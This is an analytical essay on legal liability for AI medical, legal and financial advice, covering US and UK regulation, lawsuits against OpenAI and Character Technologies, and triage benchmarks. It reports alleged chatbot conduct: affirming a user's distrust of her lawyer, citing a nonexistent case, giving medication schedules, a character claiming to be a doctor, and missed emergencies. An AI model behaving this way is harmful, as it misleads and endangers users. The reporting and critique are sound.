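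Stockbrokers traditionally had a weaker duty, which was to recommend only suitable investments. A recommendation had to make sense for at least some investors and for the particular customer, and the broker could not trade excessively. Since 2020, the SEC's Regulation Best Interest has also required brokers who advise ordinary consumers to consider costs and not put their own interests first.

Suppose two almost identical funds charge 1 percent and 0.1 percent a year, and the more expensive one pays the broker a commission. A customer who invested $200,000 in the more expensive fund would pay an extra $1,800 a year. That fund might well be suitable, but a broker would find it very hard to show that recommending it was in the customer's best interest.

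*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) says that fiduciary duty does not currently extend to conversational AI, and proposes designing assistants as if it did. The full duty would not fit a general-purpose assistant, because a landlord and a tenant can both ask ChatGPT about the same dispute, whereas a law firm could not normally act for both. A narrower duty seems more workable, such as the duty of loyalty that Kyle Logue suggests for legal and financial AI. It could bar providers from taking hidden commissions on products their assistants recommend, or from training assistants to flatter users to keep them talking. Negligence law can deal with flattery when it produces a careless answer, but it is much less useful against a hidden commission, because the recommendation may still be competent.

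### Lowe v. SEC and personalised answers

The Advisers Act applies to people who advise others about securities, such as shares and bonds, as a business and for compensation. It does not apply to a genuine newspaper, magazine or financial publication "of general and regular circulation", as Greenberg Traurig's *No Need for Seeking Alpha to Seek Registration* explains.

The Supreme Court considered the scope of that exclusion in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). The SEC had revoked Christopher Lowe's registration as an adviser after several convictions, including one for misappropriating a client's money. He kept selling newsletters that recommended particular shares, and the SEC asked a court to stop him. The Supreme Court ruled that the exclusion protected Lowe as long as his communications remained impersonal. It reasoned that Congress had meant to regulate personal advice, while his newsletters gave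 every subscriber the same recommendations.

In 2024, a federal court in New York applied *Lowe* to Seeking Alpha, a subscription website with investment articles and customisable features, and found that the publisher exclusion covered the site. According to Katten's *Judge Dismisses Case Against Seeking Alpha*, the court looked beyond surface-level customisation to whether the site really gave personalised advice.

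Many chatbot answers would probably fall outside the exclusion, although an explanation of what a bond is resembles an article. If the retired man gives his age, his savings and the date he needs the money, and the assistant tells him which shares to buy, the answer is for him alone. It does not circulate to the public, and the assistant has done much more than filter existing articles. A provider could argue that everyone uses the same software and that no person at the company has a relationship with the user. *Lowe* gives that argument some support because it contrasted publications with person-to-person relationships, but the answer still depends closely on what the user said.

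A provider that falls outside the exclusion is an investment adviser only if it also meets the rest of the definition. It can argue that its business is answering questions in general, or that it receives no compensation for advice when the assistant is free. The SEC cannot settle the point by issuing its own interpretation. National Law Review's *Second Circuit Applies Loper Bright to Reject Reliance on SEC Definition* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court overturned a finding of liability because judges must decide for themselves who is an investment adviser.

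Winning this argument would also give an injured investor only limited remedies. The Supreme Court held in *Transamerica Mortgage Advisors v. Lewis* (1979) that clients can use the Act to cancel an unlawful advisory contract and recover their fees, but not to claim damages for bad advice. The retired man might recover what he paid for his ChatGPT subscription, but any recovery of his $70,000 would still depend on state law.

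### Research and regulators on AI financial advice

There appears to be no ruling yet on whether the provider of a general-purpose AI was negligent in giving a user financial advice. The nearest decision is *Moffatt*, which concerned an airline's refund policy. Researchers and regulators have therefore said more about the question than judges have.

*AI Financial Advice* (2026) studied survey respondents' prompts and a language model's answers. Only 40 percent of the requests for investment advice mentioned the person's attitude to risk, which a human adviser would have to find out. Fewer than 3 percent of respondents named a share or fund by its ticker symbol, but the model sometimes recommended branded products, including Vanguard's. The assistant may therefore turn a general question into advice about a particular product. *From Information to Delegation* (2026) finds that conversational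 AI mostly shapes consumers' financial decisions and rarely carries them out, and warns that existing consumer protection may not fully cover that influence.

American regulators have said little about general-purpose AI that gives financial advice. *SEC Official Floats Using AI In Adviser-Retail Investor Chats* (Jarvis, 2026) reports that in February 2026 an SEC division director suggested funds and advisers could one day use AI agents to discuss disclosure documents with ordinary investors. Those firms are already regulated, so the suggestion does not establish what OpenAI must do.

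The British regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), considers general-purpose chatbots outside its remit but would probably regulate a tool built specifically to give financial advice, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). In October 2026 the FCA's Jessica Rusu asked providers of general-purpose tools for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" but set no deadline.

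Consumers often misunderstand this arrangement. EconoTimes reports that in an FCA survey of 666 adults aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were considering them, 44 percent of the younger respondents wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information was regulated. In a larger survey of 5,026 consumers, only 40 percent knew they would have no formal route to redress after getting investment advice from a general-purpose tool. Consumers who get such advice could still sue in negligence, but they could not use the cheaper complaints process open to customers of regulated firms.

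Members of the House of Lords pressed the FCA on whether to bring ChatGPT within its remit (Hughes (2026), in *FCA pressed by Lords over regulating ChatGPT*). The lawyer Gareth Fatchett calls for serious scrutiny of the regulator's conclusion that users are not receiving regulated advice (Fatchett (2026), in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*). The finding that models name particular products supports his doubts, because British law generally regulates advice about particular investments, not general comments about shares or bonds.

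If providers responded to a strict rule by refusing questions about pensions, however, many users would have nobody else to ask. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report for the FCA, says that only 9 percent of British consumers use traditional financial advice, while about 26 percent trust general-purpose AI tools for it. The review proposed a study, within three to six months, of how general-purpose models affect consumers, according to Skadden's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026). It did not recommend extending the FCA's remit immediately. In October the FCA's head of consumer investments said the FCA would not advocate a change in the law, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026).

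### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

Someone who never used the assistant can also lose money because of its bad legal advice. Graciela Dela Torre had disability insurance from Nippon Life through her employer. When Nippon stopped her benefits, she sued, and in January 2024 she accepted a settlement and gave up any further claims. A year later she wanted to reopen the case, but her lawyer told her she could not.

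The insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in a Chicago federal court in March 2026. Its complaint (Nippon Life, 2026) alleges that Dela Torre uploaded her lawyer's reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. ChatGPT allegedly agreed that he was. She dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to write a motion to reopen the case. The judge denied the motion in February 2025, saying that second thoughts were not a valid reason to reopen it. She then added Nippon to another lawsuit and filed dozens more documents, one of which cited a decision that Nippon says does not exist.

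Nippon makes three claims:

- OpenAI intentionally interfered with the settlement by inducing Dela Torre to break it.
- OpenAI helped her to abuse the court process.
- OpenAI practised law in Illinois without a licence.

It wants about $300,000 for its costs, $10 million in punitive damages, and an order to stop OpenAI practising law in the state.

Nippon did not sue in negligence, probably because that claim would have been weak. Its loss was purely financial, and a lawyer generally owes no duty of care to the opposing side. Its first claim instead requires proof that OpenAI knew about the settlement and intended the breach. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT cannot have that knowledge or intent because it only predicts text. Nippon replies that the defendant is OpenAI, which trained the model and monitored users' chats (Kalish, 2026, *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*). The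 court may therefore have to consider whether a company knows what is in messages that none of its employees has read, a question that also matters in Wan's case.

OpenAI asked the judge in May to dismiss the suit. It said ChatGPT "neither has nor uses any degree of legal knowledge or skill", according to The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer’s Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026). OpenAI also said that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself with ChatGPT's help and was responsible for her own arguments. The case was still pending on 9 October 2026, and later news reports mention no ruling.

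Kalish accuses OpenAI of taking inconsistent positions, because it also praises ChatGPT as a tool that improves access to justice. The two positions are easier to reconcile than he suggests, since a legal textbook can help people without knowing or intending anything. But if a user sued for negligence, OpenAI would have to explain why a product without any legal skill was drafting motions.

Dela Torre herself would struggle to win such a case. A careful answer would have told her that her lawyer was probably right, so she could not easily show that better advice would have won her more money from Nippon. At most, she could claim her own expenses from pursuing hopeless claims, but Nippon bore most of the cost. If a lawyer had filed those motions for her, the judge could have made the lawyer pay some of Nippon's cost under the federal rule against frivolous filings. Because Dela Torre signed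 them herself, the rule applied to her and not to OpenAI.

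## Licensing laws and safe harbours as ready-made standards

A judge with no precedent on careful AI advice can sometimes borrow a rule from a statute. American states have long made it a crime to practise medicine without a licence, and since 2025 several have passed laws about health advice from chatbots. If breaking such a law counts as carelessness, an injured user may not have to show what a reasonable AI company would have done. Legislatures can also protect companies from liability if they meet stated conditions.

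### The fifth count in Winters

Scott Winters's fifth claim tries to turn two licensing statutes into a standard of care. Lawyers call this negligence per se. In California it depends on the California Legislature's *Evidence Code section 669*, which presumes that a defendant was careless if four things are true:

- The defendant violated a statute, ordinance or regulation.
- The violation caused death or injury to a person or property.
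- The harm came from the kind of event the law was designed to prevent.
- The injured person belonged to the group the law was meant to protect.

The jury normally decides the first two points, and the judge decides the others. The defendant can still rebut the presumption by proving that it did what a person of ordinary prudence "who desired to comply with the law" would have done.

The presumption matters most when the evidence is evenly balanced. *CA Ev Code § 521* (California Legislature, 2016) normally requires the person who alleges carelessness to prove it. If the jurors thought OpenAI was exactly as likely to have been careful as careless, Winters would lose under that rule but win under section 669.

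In Tech Justice Law's *Scott Winters v. OpenAI, Inc*, Winters's lawyers rely on section 2052 of California's Business and Professions Code, which bans unlicensed medical practice. In the alternative, they rely on section 4999.9, which bars AI systems from implying that a licensed person is giving the advice. They should have little trouble showing that section 2052 was meant to protect people like Winters from this kind of harm. States license doctors to protect the public from people who cannot treat them safely, and Winters says he was hurt by incompetent treatment. It is harder to show that OpenAI violated the statute and that the violation caused his embolism.

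### Whether software can practise medicine

California's *Business and Professions Code section 2052* applies to any person who "diagnoses, treats, operates for, or prescribes for" a physical or mental condition without a certificate. Offenders can be fined up to $10,000 and sent to prison. ChatGPT is not a person, but OpenAI legally is, because the definition in *Business and Professions Code Section 2030-2041* (2010) includes corporations. A court would therefore have to decide whether OpenAI diagnosed Winters by running ChatGPT, which told him he had dysautonomia.

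If OpenAI had paid an unlicensed person to type the same messages, few lawyers would doubt that it had broken the law. OpenAI can answer that practising medicine means exercising human judgement about a patient, and that nobody at the company exercised such judgement about Winters. It can add that a medical textbook doesn't practise medicine either, although a textbook does not match its descriptions to the reader's symptoms. In January 2025, California's attorney general published an advisory on AI in healthcare, which took the position that California does not allow anyone to delegate medical practice to AI. Alston & Bird (2026) cite it as an early example of a state addressing the practice of medicine by AI. The advisory does not bind a court, but it came out before most of Winters's health conversations, so OpenAI cannot easily say that the idea was unheard of.

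The claim is also harder to make because Winters lives in Florida, and American licensing boards generally treat remote care as happening where the patient is. OpenAI can argue that if anyone practised medicine on him, it was outside California. His lawyers would have to reply that the company makes its decisions in San Francisco, and that the words about diagnosing do not mention the patient's location.

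California exempts some unlicensed practitioners, such as herbalists, under sections 2053.5 and 2053.6. They must tell clients in writing that they are not licensed physicians and get a signed acknowledgement. They lose the exemption if they recommend stopping a prescription drug, or wilfully diagnose and treat someone in a way that risks serious harm. The complaint alleges that OpenAI does not qualify, but read literally, it also states that OpenAI did neither of those things, which would help the company. The lawyers presumably meant the reverse. Their better point is that OpenAI never made the required disclosure.

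The condition about prescription drugs could matter more in Bowen Wan's case. A schedule that reduces lamotrigine to zero looks very much like a recommendation to stop a prescribed drug, although OpenAI could argue that stopping was Wan's idea. Her parents also allege that ChatGPT was effectively practising medicine without a licence, Law360 reported.

Section 2052 is a poor standard for AI advice mainly because it doesn't distinguish between good and bad answers, so it gives a jury little help in identifying careless diagnoses. If telling a user that a rash is probably eczema is a diagnosis, ChatGPT may break the law many thousands of times a day, mostly without hurting anyone. A judge will be reluctant to read a criminal statute that way.

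### A law that began after the injury

The argument from section 4999.9 is weaker and will probably fail. The governor approved the section on 11 October 2025, and the California Board of Psychology's *Legislative Advisory* gives its operative date as 1 January 2026, but Winters had his embolism on 13 July 2025. California courts presume that a new statute applies only to later conduct unless the legislature clearly says otherwise, and the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025), which created the section, contains no such statement. The fifth count gives the operative date but doesn't explain how the law could cover conversations from the summer of 2025.

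Wan's parents do not have that problem, since her plan began on 16 January 2026, but they would still have to satisfy the section's wording. It prohibits any "term, letter, or phrase" which implies that the advice comes from a natural person with a healthcare licence. Winters's lawyers rely on ChatGPT's confident tone and its use of his medical history, but a tone is not a term or phrase, and Winters knew he was using software. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2025) describes the law's purpose as stopping AI systems from misrepresenting themselves as licensed professionals.

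Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies in May 2026, alleging that a character called Emilie claimed to be a doctor and to have attended medical school. ArentFox Schiff also mention an invented licence number. Cooley (2026) notes that in Pennsylvania merely claiming to be authorised may count as unlicensed practice, even if the chatbot provides no care. Character Technologies says its characters are fictional and that every chat carries a prominent disclaimer. Alston & Bird doubt that this defence will be enough against such specific claims. In 2025, the Texas attorney general had investigated companies that allegedly marketed chatbots as health professionals. Faegre Drinker (2025) thought this might be the first attempt to apply medical licensing laws to chatbot companies.

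A provider can obey section 4999.9 and still let its assistant give users dangerous dosing schedules. The notes to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 418. Presumption of Negligence per se*, a standard jury instruction, quote a ruling under which violating a law raises a presumption of negligence, but complying with it "does not prove the absence of negligence".

Licensing boards enforce section 4999.9 and can ask a court for an injunction. Each use of a prohibited phrase is a separate violation. The section doesn't mention lawsuits by injured users, but Winters's lawyers argue that section 669 applies anyway. They are right in principle, because California courts often take a standard of care from a statute that gives victims no right to sue. An injured user would still need an ordinary negligence claim in which to apply that standard.

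Other claimants are making similar arguments. David Rosenthal, from Washington state, says he was hospitalised with mental health problems in 2025, soon after he began consulting ChatGPT. He alleges that it helped him choose medications, told him what doses to take and reassured him when he disregarded his doctor, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026). He accuses OpenAI of violating California law, but if he relies on section 4999.9 he faces the same problem with dates as Winters. Michael Lines, who attempted suicide after long conversations with GPT-4o, also bases a negligence claim on California's business code, in a complaint filed by Tech Justice Law.

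### Brown v. Shyne and what New York did next

Even if OpenAI did practise medicine without a licence, the missing licence did not necessarily hurt anybody. The best-known statement of this objection is the New York Court of Appeals' decision in *Brown v. Shyne*. In 1923 Miss Brown, who had laryngitis, went to Shyne, a chiropractor with no licence to practise medicine. She became paralysed after the last of nine treatments. The trial judge told the jurors that they could treat the missing licence as some evidence of negligence, and they awarded her $10,000.

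In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), Judge Lehman's majority opinion overturned the award and ordered a new trial. He reasoned that a licence "confers no additional skill upon the practitioner". Brown had no complaint about the missing licence if Shyne had treated her skilfully, and a licence would not have protected her if he had treated her badly. Lehman accepted that Shyne could not have injured her if he had obeyed the law and stayed out of practice, but the law existed to protect patients from unskilled treatment, so she had to prove that the treatment was unskilled.

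The reasoning is at least as strong for software. A person's lack of a medical licence might hint at a lack of ability, since they may have failed the exams, but ChatGPT's doesn't, because no version can get a licence, however good it is. In California, OpenAI could use Lehman's argument on the second element of section 669, which requires that the *violation* caused the injury. Winters was hurt because the answer about his groin was wrong, and the same answer from a licensed doctor would have done the same damage.

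His lawyers can reply that a company with no licence can comply with the statute only by not diagnosing. If ChatGPT had not diagnosed dysautonomia, it would not have given him a recovery plan for it. This is a reasonable argument about causation, but it would make OpenAI presumptively careless whenever a sound diagnosis led to harm, and Lehman rejected that result.

The rest of Lehman's opinion is more useful to Winters. He held that an unlicensed practitioner who offers treatment must meet the same professional standard as those who offer it lawfully. A court that followed him would apply the standard of care Winters wants and compare ChatGPT's treatment advice with a doctor's. But it would not presume that OpenAI had breached that standard, so Winters would need a medical expert to show that the advice fell short.

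New York's legislature changed the rule in the same year. Staley (1927), in *Monohan v. Devinny*, described the new statute as making the lack of a certificate "presumptive evidence of a lack of skill". The current version, as published by the New York State Senate, makes unauthorised medical practice prima facie evidence of negligence when it contributed to an injury. A jury may find negligence on that evidence alone, but it does not have to. New York has therefore abandoned *Brown* on this point, although judges in states without such a statute can still find its reasoning persuasive. A New York user would still have to convince a court that the provider was practising medicine.

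*Monohan* also shows that defendants held to a doctor's standard can gain a doctor's legal protections. The claimant said that chiropractors had fractured her spine. Staley reasoned that since chiropractors had to meet a physician's standard, they also got the two-year time limit for malpractice claims, so she had sued too late. California partly avoids this result because its malpractice cap on pain-and-suffering damages protects only licensed providers, so OpenAI could be held to a doctor's standard without the cap's protection.

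Licensing laws could in theory also supply the standard of care for legal advice, and National Law Review lists unlicensed practice of law among Nippon Life's claims against OpenAI. But section 669 requires "death or injury to person or property". A user who loses a lawsuit after a wrong answer about a deadline would have to persuade the court that the lost claim was property.

### State laws on chatbots and licensed advice

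The newest state laws mostly concern healthcare, and especially therapy. Like California's section 4999.9, some regulate what a company or its chatbot claims to be. Others regulate what the chatbot does:

- Nevada's law of 2025 prohibits companies from representing that an AI system can provide professional mental healthcare. It also bans systems "specifically programmed" to provide it, with penalties of up to $15,000.
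- Illinois went further in August 2025. Nobody may offer therapy to the public there, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The maximum penalty is $10,000 per violation, and the law exempts self-help materials that do not purport to offer therapy.
- Utah allows mental health chatbots but regulates their advertising and use of personal data, and requires them to disclose that they are not human.

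ArentFox Schiff adds Delaware's HB 191 and Tennessee's SB 1580 to the list of newly enacted laws. It advises healthcare providers to check whether their AI tools diagnose, recommend treatment or produce personalised health plans, because any of these might trigger such statutes.

Most of these laws are hard to apply to general-purpose assistants. OpenAI did not specifically program ChatGPT to provide therapy, so it has a good argument that Nevada's law does not cover ChatGPT, even if thousands of Nevadans use it as a therapist. In Illinois, a court would have to decide whether a long conversation about someone's depression is therapy or an interactive form of self-help. These laws also specify almost nothing about what a careful answer should contain, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a user who reports a tender groin.

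### Protection for companies that meet conditions

A safe harbour gives a company a reason to meet a standard voluntarily. Utah's statute on mental health chatbots already has one in force. To qualify, a company must write a safety policy, file it with the state and follow it. It must also involve licensed therapists in developing the chatbot and test that the chatbot's output poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed human. A company that can prove it did all this has a defence to certain state claims, including one for unlicensed practice. The statute does not settle a negligence suit by an injured user, but the user's lawyers would want to see the test results.

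Proposals for wider protection differ mainly in who checks the company. US Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. It relies on published documents, including a model card, which describes a model's training, tests and limits, and a specification of how the developer wants the model to behave. In California, state senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 proposed private certifiers chosen by the state. Fathom, an American policy organisation, supports independent verification bodies, in which experts would keep updating the standard and check companies against it.

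| Proposal | Conditions | Effect in a lawsuit | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE Act | Publish and update the model card and specification; tell professional users about known limits and failures | Immunity for errors when a licensed professional uses the AI to serve a client, unless the developer was reckless or dishonest | Does not appear to have become law |
| SB 813, as proposed in 2025 | Certification by a private body designated by the attorney general | The certificate helps the developer defend claims for injury or property damage | Does not appear to have become law |
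| Independent verification bodies | Meet safety standards that experts set and update | Typically a presumption of reasonable care, which the claimant can rebut | No court appears to have applied one in an injury case |

The RISE Act would not have affected Winters or Wan, because no professional was using ChatGPT on their behalf. Suppose instead that a neurologist had asked ChatGPT for Wan's schedule and passed it on without checking. The neurologist would be liable for malpractice, and OpenAI would be immune if it had met the Act's documentation requirements. This is defensible when the professional can spot the mistake, but less so when a competent neurologist could easily miss it. In that second situation, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thought a developer might owe patients a duty.

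The bill would, however, reward companies for disclosing risks. A candid report like the one on GPT-4o that Winters's lawyers cite against OpenAI would help a developer earn immunity. Such a rule would ease Ramakrishnan's worry that lawsuits discourage disclosure. But the developer would not have to fix the dangerous weaknesses it disclosed.

The claimant in a negligence case already has to prove carelessness, so a presumption of reasonable care that merely repeats this adds little, although an official certificate may impress jurors. The presumption would have a much greater effect if the law required unusually strong evidence to rebut it, or if it also covered strict product liability, where careful conduct is normally no defence. With immunity, once the company has proved that it met the conditions, the jury never considers whether it was careless.

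Suppose certification requires the invented provider from the discussion of Hand's formula to adopt safeguards that prevent four of its 20 injuries a year. A further safeguard would cost $6 million and prevent ten more injuries, saving $20 million, so leaving it out is plainly careless. But if certification brings immunity, the provider has no legal reason to add it. Under a rebuttable presumption, an injured user could still win by proving that the provider knew about the safeguard and rejected it.

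### The case for and against fixing a standard early

Fathom's main argument for acting early is that a jury sets the standard only after somebody has been hurt. Jurors are also not experts, and Fathom sympathises with the juror who will have to decide whether a company chose reasonable tests ten years earlier, in a field that was then new. By then, companies may learn little from the verdict about what to do next. Winters's case already shows some of this. More than a year after his collapse, no court has ruled on reasonable care, and OpenAI has changed its leading model several times since GPT-4o.

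Early rules would also help claimants who cannot afford an expert on AI development. The lack of such an expert was part of Mark Walters's difficulty in his case against OpenAI. And a licensing board can act against a reckless company before anyone is injured.

But a legislature that acts early has to guess which harms will occur. In 2025, California guessed that chatbots would pretend to be doctors, and Pennsylvania alleges that some do. Winters and Wan's parents describe a different problem, in which an assistant that everyone knew was software allegedly talked its users out of getting help. A statute aimed at false titles would do little to prevent that. A broad ban on diagnosis would do more, but it would also block the answers that send people to hospital in time.

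Lawsuits can also uncover information that a legislature needs, because claimants can demand the providers' records. A legislature that granted immunity before anyone had seen those records would not know how large the risk was. Fathom accepts that claimants must be able to take their cases to court and that courts must be able to keep developing the law. A rebuttable presumption fits both conditions better than immunity does.

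The best early rules are probably narrow ones on which doctors already agree. A legislature could require an assistant to tell users with clear emergency symptoms to call an ambulance, and forbid it from advising patients to hide a change of medication from the doctor who prescribed it. New models would not make such rules outdated. For everything else, a presumption with an expiry date would at least force lawmakers to reconsider it. Utah's condition, that a chatbot be no riskier than a licensed therapist, is more ambitious, and a company can honestly claim to meet it only if it can reliably measure both risks.

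## What tests of medical, legal and financial advice have found

Published tests of AI advice rarely measure injury rates, which Utah's comparison between a chatbot and a licensed therapist would require. In most tests, researchers give a model written cases and grade its answers. This can show that the model misses emergencies, but not how many users stay at home as a result. Far fewer studies examine what ordinary people decide when they use a chatbot. In the best-known one, people using chatbots did much worse than the same chatbots did alone.

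That result raises the problem of construct validity, which is how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A model can score well on questions about blood clots and still not ask a dizzy man how long he has been sitting down.

### How HealthBench turns doctors' criteria into a score

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, consists of 5,000 realistic health conversations and more than 48,000 criteria for judging the replies, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *HealthBench*. National Law Review's *HealthBench* adds that 262 physicians from 26 specialties worked on the criteria and on checking the grading. The model under test writes the next reply in each conversation, and a second model decides which criteria the reply meets. Each criterion carries up to 10 points, or as few as −10 if it describes something a good reply would avoid. The score for a conversation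 is

score = points earned ÷ total of the positive points available

Suppose a user writes that he has spent five weeks in a recliner and that his groin is now tender. With invented criteria, the scoring of two replies might look like this:

| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells him to be examined that day for a possible blood clot | 10 | Yes | No |
| Asks about chest pain and shortness of breath | 7 | Yes | Yes |
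| Explains why sitting still for weeks can cause clots | 6 | No | Yes |
| Suggests what to tell his doctor at the next appointment | 4 | No | Yes |
| Describes how to ease the discomfort | 3 | No | Yes |
| Says the tenderness is harmless | −8 | No | No |
| Total out of 30 | | 17 (57%) | 20 (67%) |

Reply B scores higher, although only reply A tells the man to see a doctor that day. The score is a sum of points, so several useful extras can outweigh the most important sentence. An average of 58 percent on HealthBench therefore does not mean that 58 percent of the replies were safe, or that the other 42 percent were dangerous.

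OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives these scores for three of the company's models:

| Version of the test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (the most difficult conversations) | 31.5 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Consensus (criteria that several physicians agreed on) | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| HealthBench Professional (questions from clinicians) | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |

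These scores are adjusted for length, because a longer reply has more chances to meet a criterion. On HealthBench Professional, OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-6 Astra's replies averaged 3,185 characters, so its raw score of 68.2 fell by about 3.5 points. OpenAI believes the original HealthBench is approaching a "noise ceiling" for the best models, which would explain why the scores in the first row hardly change. OpenAI corrected Astra's results 19 days after publishing them because it had misconfigured the test.

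On HealthBench, physicians who wrote replies without AI did worse than the most advanced models of 2025, National Law Review reports, although physicians could improve the replies of older models. Part of the gap may come from length, since a busy doctor tends to write less than a chatbot.

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) compared models with physicians more directly. Physicians answered representative health conversations with unlimited time and internet access, but without AI. A separate panel of physicians then compared these answers with those of several models, reviewing 3,500 responses in all. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant, a model available to free users, above the physicians on every criterion. It also found that the model was less likely than the physicians to miss warning signs or fail to refer people.

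If the comparison is sound, a provider could argue that its assistant's written answers match a doctor's. But OpenAI chose the conversations and ran the study itself, and a representative sample of health questions probably contains few emergencies. Doctors also do not usually treat patients by typing a single reply to someone they cannot examine.

### ChatGPT Health and 64 answers about emergencies

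OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer health feature, in January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) report in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* that it under-triaged 51.6 percent of emergencies, meaning that it advised less urgent care than the patient needed. Critics of AI health advice quote this figure more often than any other.

The researchers wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each, one with symptoms and history only and one that added findings such as laboratory results. They then varied four things about the patient in each of these 60 cases: race, sex, whether someone had wrongly played down or exaggerated the symptoms, and whether insurance, transport or work made it hard to get care. Each of the four had two options, so every case was tested under 16 conditions, giving 960 answers. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four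 levels of urgency, from monitoring the problem at home to going to the emergency department. Three physicians had already set the correct level, or two neighbouring levels where both were reasonable.

Only 64 of the 960 answers concerned clear emergencies, and ChatGPT Health under-triaged 33 of them. All 33 recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The 64 answers came from four vignettes about two illnesses: a severe asthma attack, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The under-triage was very uneven:

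| Illness | Under-triaged with symptoms only | Under-triaged with test results added |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 15 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 0 of 16 | 5 of 16 |

In the asthma case, ChatGPT Health identified rising carbon dioxide in the patient's blood, an early sign of failing breathing, but discounted it because he could still speak in full sentences. In the diabetes case, it made five mistakes, all when it was given laboratory results, some of which it called reassuring. Four of the five mistakes involved Black patients, but there were only eight answers for each race, and the study found no significant effect of race overall.

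The researchers also tested four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health did not under-triage any of these cases in 128 answers. Adding these answers to the first set lowers the under-triage rate from 52 to 17 percent (33 of 192). Neither figure estimates how often the product misses real emergencies, because that depends on how many of its users have asthma attacks and how many have strokes. The test does show that in January 2026 ChatGPT Health handled one serious asthma presentation badly almost every time.

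Many answers also recommended more care than necessary. Of 128 answers about patients who only needed to stay at home, 83 recommended more, usually a scheduled appointment, though none sent the patient to an emergency department.

A suspected clot in a deep vein, which is closer to Winters's case, was one of the borderline scenarios. Across the borderline cases, only 3 of 480 answers fell below the level that the physicians considered safe. But 13.3 percent of answers in these cases changed when other people offered false reassurance or alarm, compared with 3.3 percent otherwise. Slightly more than half of all the changes were towards less urgent care.

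The most troubling result may concern a 27-year-old patient who said he had thought about taking a lot of pills. ChatGPT Health showed a banner with a crisis line in all 16 conditions when he gave only his symptoms, but never when the researchers added normal blood results. The patient was equally at risk in both versions, so this comparison does not depend on whether the cases represent ordinary users.

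OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study's design was "a misleading reflection of" ChatGPT Health's "performance in real-world scenarios." A spokesperson also told Medical Economics that the company built ChatGPT Health for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, not for a single recommendation from a single prompt.

That objection has some experimental support. Ramaswamy and colleagues used a single template, which required a letter from A to D and told the model to choose even if it would normally ask a question. In *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) used their own asthma case to test five models, 25 times each with the letters and 25 times without. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 answers when it had to pick a letter, and in all 25 when it could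 write freely. Two Gemini models improved from 6 and 0 correct answers to 25 each, while two Claude models were correct all 25 times in both formats.

Some results in the same paper count against a simple reading of its title. When the researchers used Ramaswamy's original prompts, including the letters, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department every time for both illnesses, while Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 16 of 32 answers. Removing the restrictions from those prompts improved some models' results and worsened others'. The researchers could not test ChatGPT Health because it was unavailable in Australia. AI models wrote the scenarios, and two of the tested models also graded the free-text answers. The results make it hard to treat the 51.6 percent figure as a general rate, but they do not show that ChatGPT Health was safe.

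More recent models have done better on other cases, although the tests differ too much to compare directly. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* examined answers to patients' questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended less urgent care than needed in 4 of 50 high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 8, and Grok 4.1 did so in 11.

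The mix of cases in a test can raise a model's score as well as lower it. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models chose the right level of urgency 89 percent of the time, but half of the 50 vignettes were emergencies. A program that always sent people to the emergency department would have scored 50 percent. A model that correctly judged 98 percent of emergencies and 80 percent of other cases would score 89 percent on such a test, but only about 80 percent if one in fifty users had an emergency.

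The Ramaswamy study also lacks a comparison with professionals, which matters for the standard of care. Physicians decided the correct answers, but no separate group of doctors or telephone nurses took the same test. Doctors miss emergencies too, and the study does not show whether 33 mistakes in 64 answers is far worse than a competent professional would do with the same written information. The researchers do say that no experienced clinician would delay treating these patients.

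### What happens when people use the chatbot

None of those tests included users. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in Britain. Each participant read a scenario, such as a sudden severe headache, and had to say which conditions might explain it and what to do next, from looking after oneself to calling an ambulance. Participants used one of three chatbots or were in a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home.

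On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right action in 56.3 percent. Participants who used the same models did no better than the control group, naming a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases and choosing the right action in fewer than 44.2 percent.

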